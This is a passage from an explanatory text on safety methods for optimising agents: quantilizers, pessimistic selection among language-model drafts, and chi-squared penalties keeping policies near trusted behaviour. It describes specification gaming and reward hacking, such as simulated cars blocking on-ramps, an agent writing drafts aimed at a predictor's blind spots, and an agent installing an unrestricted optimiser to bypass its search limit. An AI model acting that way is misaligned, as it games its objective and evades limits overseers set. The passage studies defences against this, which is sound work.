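In the example with a million proposals, suppose that the roughly 940,500 that pass the guardrail serve as the trusted distribution. With q = 0.001, the agent draws one at random from the 940 with the highest payoffs. A randomly chosen passing proposal is harmful about once in a million times, and drawing only from the top thousandth can raise that probability at most a thousandfold. The probability of harm therefore falls from 63% under full search to at most about one in a thousand. It reaches this limit because any harmful proposal that passes is among the 940.

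Choosing the best of 1,000 random draws satisfies the same limit, since it also can't make any action more than 1,000 times as likely. But it does slightly worse on average. If the actions' values follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while a random action from the top thousandth averages 3.4. This fits Taylor's proof that a quantilizer is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected cost.

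An agent that aims only for a good enough result could bypass the limit on its own search by building or running an unrestricted optimiser. In the hospital, it might install a program that searches for scheduling rules by itself. If the staff would hardly ever do this, a quantilizer probably won't either, because the action then has a very low probability in the trusted distribution.

### Weaknesses of quantilizers

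The limit is relative to the trusted distribution, so that distribution must already be very safe. If one in a thousand of the staff's own changes is harmful and the managers accept a risk of one in a hundred, q must be at least 0.1, which allows at most 3.3 bits of selection.

It is also hard to obtain a trusted distribution large enough for strong selection. The top thousandth of 10,000 past changes is ten changes, and the hospital has already made them. For new ideas, the developers would need a model that imitates the staff, and its rare outputs may not resemble anything the staff would do. Suppose one in 10,000 of its outputs is an odd, harmful action that passes the guardrail and has a very high payoff. With q = 0.001, such actions would make up a tenth of those the agent draws from. If the agent writes the drafts, the distribution may not be trustworthy at all, since an agent that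 has learned from past approvals may mostly write drafts that fall in the predictor's blind spot.

Risk also accumulates over many actions. If each action has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in a thousand independent decisions is again 63%. The risk is greater when a harmful plan has several steps. Suppose a plan needs three unusual changes, and the staff would make each one once in a thousand times and all three once in a billion. If each change scores higher than anything else available at that step, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 makes all three every time. Ten bits of selection at each step add up to 30 bits for the whole plan. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this may be part of the reason. The agent could instead rank whole plans and draw one from the top thousandth, which would keep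 the total at 10 bits, but then the developers would need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

The agent also becomes less useful. If payoffs follow a bell curve, the loss is moderate, because the top thousandth averages 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. But if most of the value comes from one idea in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will almost never pick it.

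Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, the agent controlled a hopping robot and was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. The quantilizers learned from the top fraction of recorded human attempts. They did better on all three tasks than an agent that fully optimised the flawed objective. One quantilizer, which learned from the top 1% of attempts (q = 0.01), did much better on the hopping task than imitation of all the attempts. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, which involved a car between two hills and a pinball game. The top 1% of the pinball data was only about four of 380 games, which may have been too few to learn from.

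Carey also points out that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) independently developed a form of quantilization for planning in a learned world model. This is the closest application to a consequence predictor, though they did not analyse in much detail why it works.

### Selection that more drafts do not make worse

A quantilizer treats every action in the top fraction alike. Huang and colleagues propose a softer rule for choosing among a language model's drafts by their reward-model scores. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies the probability of each draft by

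max{0, (score − λ) / β}.

The developers choose β, which sets how cautious the method is, and the algorithm calculates λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose four equally likely drafts have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.5, and the method picks the best-scoring draft 75% of the time and the second best 25% of the time. With β = 0.3, the method is more cautious and picks the top three drafts 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

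If scores lie between 0 and 1, the method makes no draft more than about 1/β times as likely as before, however many drafts the language model writes. A version of the quantilizer's limit on harm therefore applies, with 1/β in place of 1/q. But in best-of-N sampling, a draft can become up to N times as likely, so generating more drafts weakens the protection.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the method's worst-case loss is within a constant factor of their lower limit for all selection methods. This guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of drafts grows. But the right β depends on the reward model's average error and on how rare good answers are among the drafts, which the developers may not know.

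In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered questions in mathematics and science, with up to 8,192 drafts per question. On primary-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method therefore seems to help most when the reward model is poor. It had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured it, because the researchers tuned β but not the number of drafts.

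### Staying close to trusted behaviour over time

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) limit how far the overall behaviour of an agent that acts repeatedly departs from that of a trusted policy. One of their simulations illustrates Goodhart's law. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times while people drive normally. But when simulated self-driving cars learned to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never arrived.

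Let ρ be the correlation between predicted and real reward over the situations and actions that occur under the trusted policy. Let C again be an average ratio over the agent's behaviour, this time of how often its policy produces a combination of situation and action to how often the trusted policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

real improvement ≥ [predicted improvement − √((1 − ρ²) × (C − 1))] / ρ,

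where both improvements are relative to the trusted policy and in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. C − 1 is known as the χ² divergence. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent is certain to do better than the trusted policy.

The theorem guarantees a real improvement only when selection is mild. Suppose an agent faces a single decision with a correlation of 0.9 and predicted rewards that follow a bell curve. If it draws at random from the top quarter, C is 4, the predicted improvement is 1.27 standard deviations, and the real improvement is at least 0.57. The guarantee falls to 0.50 for the top tenth and disappears for anything stricter than about the top 4%, which is less than five bits of selection. These guarantees cover the worst case. If the real rewards also followed a bell curve and were linearly related to the predicted ones, drawing from even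 the top thousandth would improve the real reward by about 3 standard deviations. The quantilizer in the hospital could safely apply 10 bits of selection because it started from a known harm rate of one in a million, which is much stronger information than a correlation of 0.9.

The training method ORPO takes the predicted reward and subtracts a penalty based on the χ² divergence. This penalty reacts much more strongly to actions the trusted policy rarely takes than the usual penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the trusted policy takes an action once in a million times and the agent takes it once in a hundred. This adds about 0.09 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence but about 100 to the χ² divergence.

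Second, the penalty applies to the situations the agent brings about as well as to its choices in each one. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step eventually pushed patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, an agent that removes one emergency slot from the schedule each day never does anything very unusual, but after ninety days the hospital may have no room for emergencies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on the choices alone can guarantee an improvement.

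The table shows the real reward in three of their simulations, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs with the best penalty strength. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Optimised without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
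| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the real reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the trusted policy in all three tests. With the χ² penalty on situations and choices, it did better than the trusted policy each time, while the penalty on choices clearly helped only in traffic. In a fourth test, with a language model that answered single questions, both kinds of penalty prevented the collapse in performance, and the χ² penalty worked slightly better.

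A hospital would find it harder to get these results, because the researchers could pick the best penalty strength by measuring the real reward. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation ρ, and so some knowledge of the real reward under the trusted policy. ORPO can't calculate the divergence exactly, so it trains another network to estimate it, and an agent might learn to exploit that network's errors too. In the pandemic simulation, where the agent decided how strict a lockdown should be, the best penalised policy in any test reached only −10.24, compared with −2.65 for an agent trained on the real reward. The best policies there probably differ so much from the trusted one that an agent held close to it can't find them.
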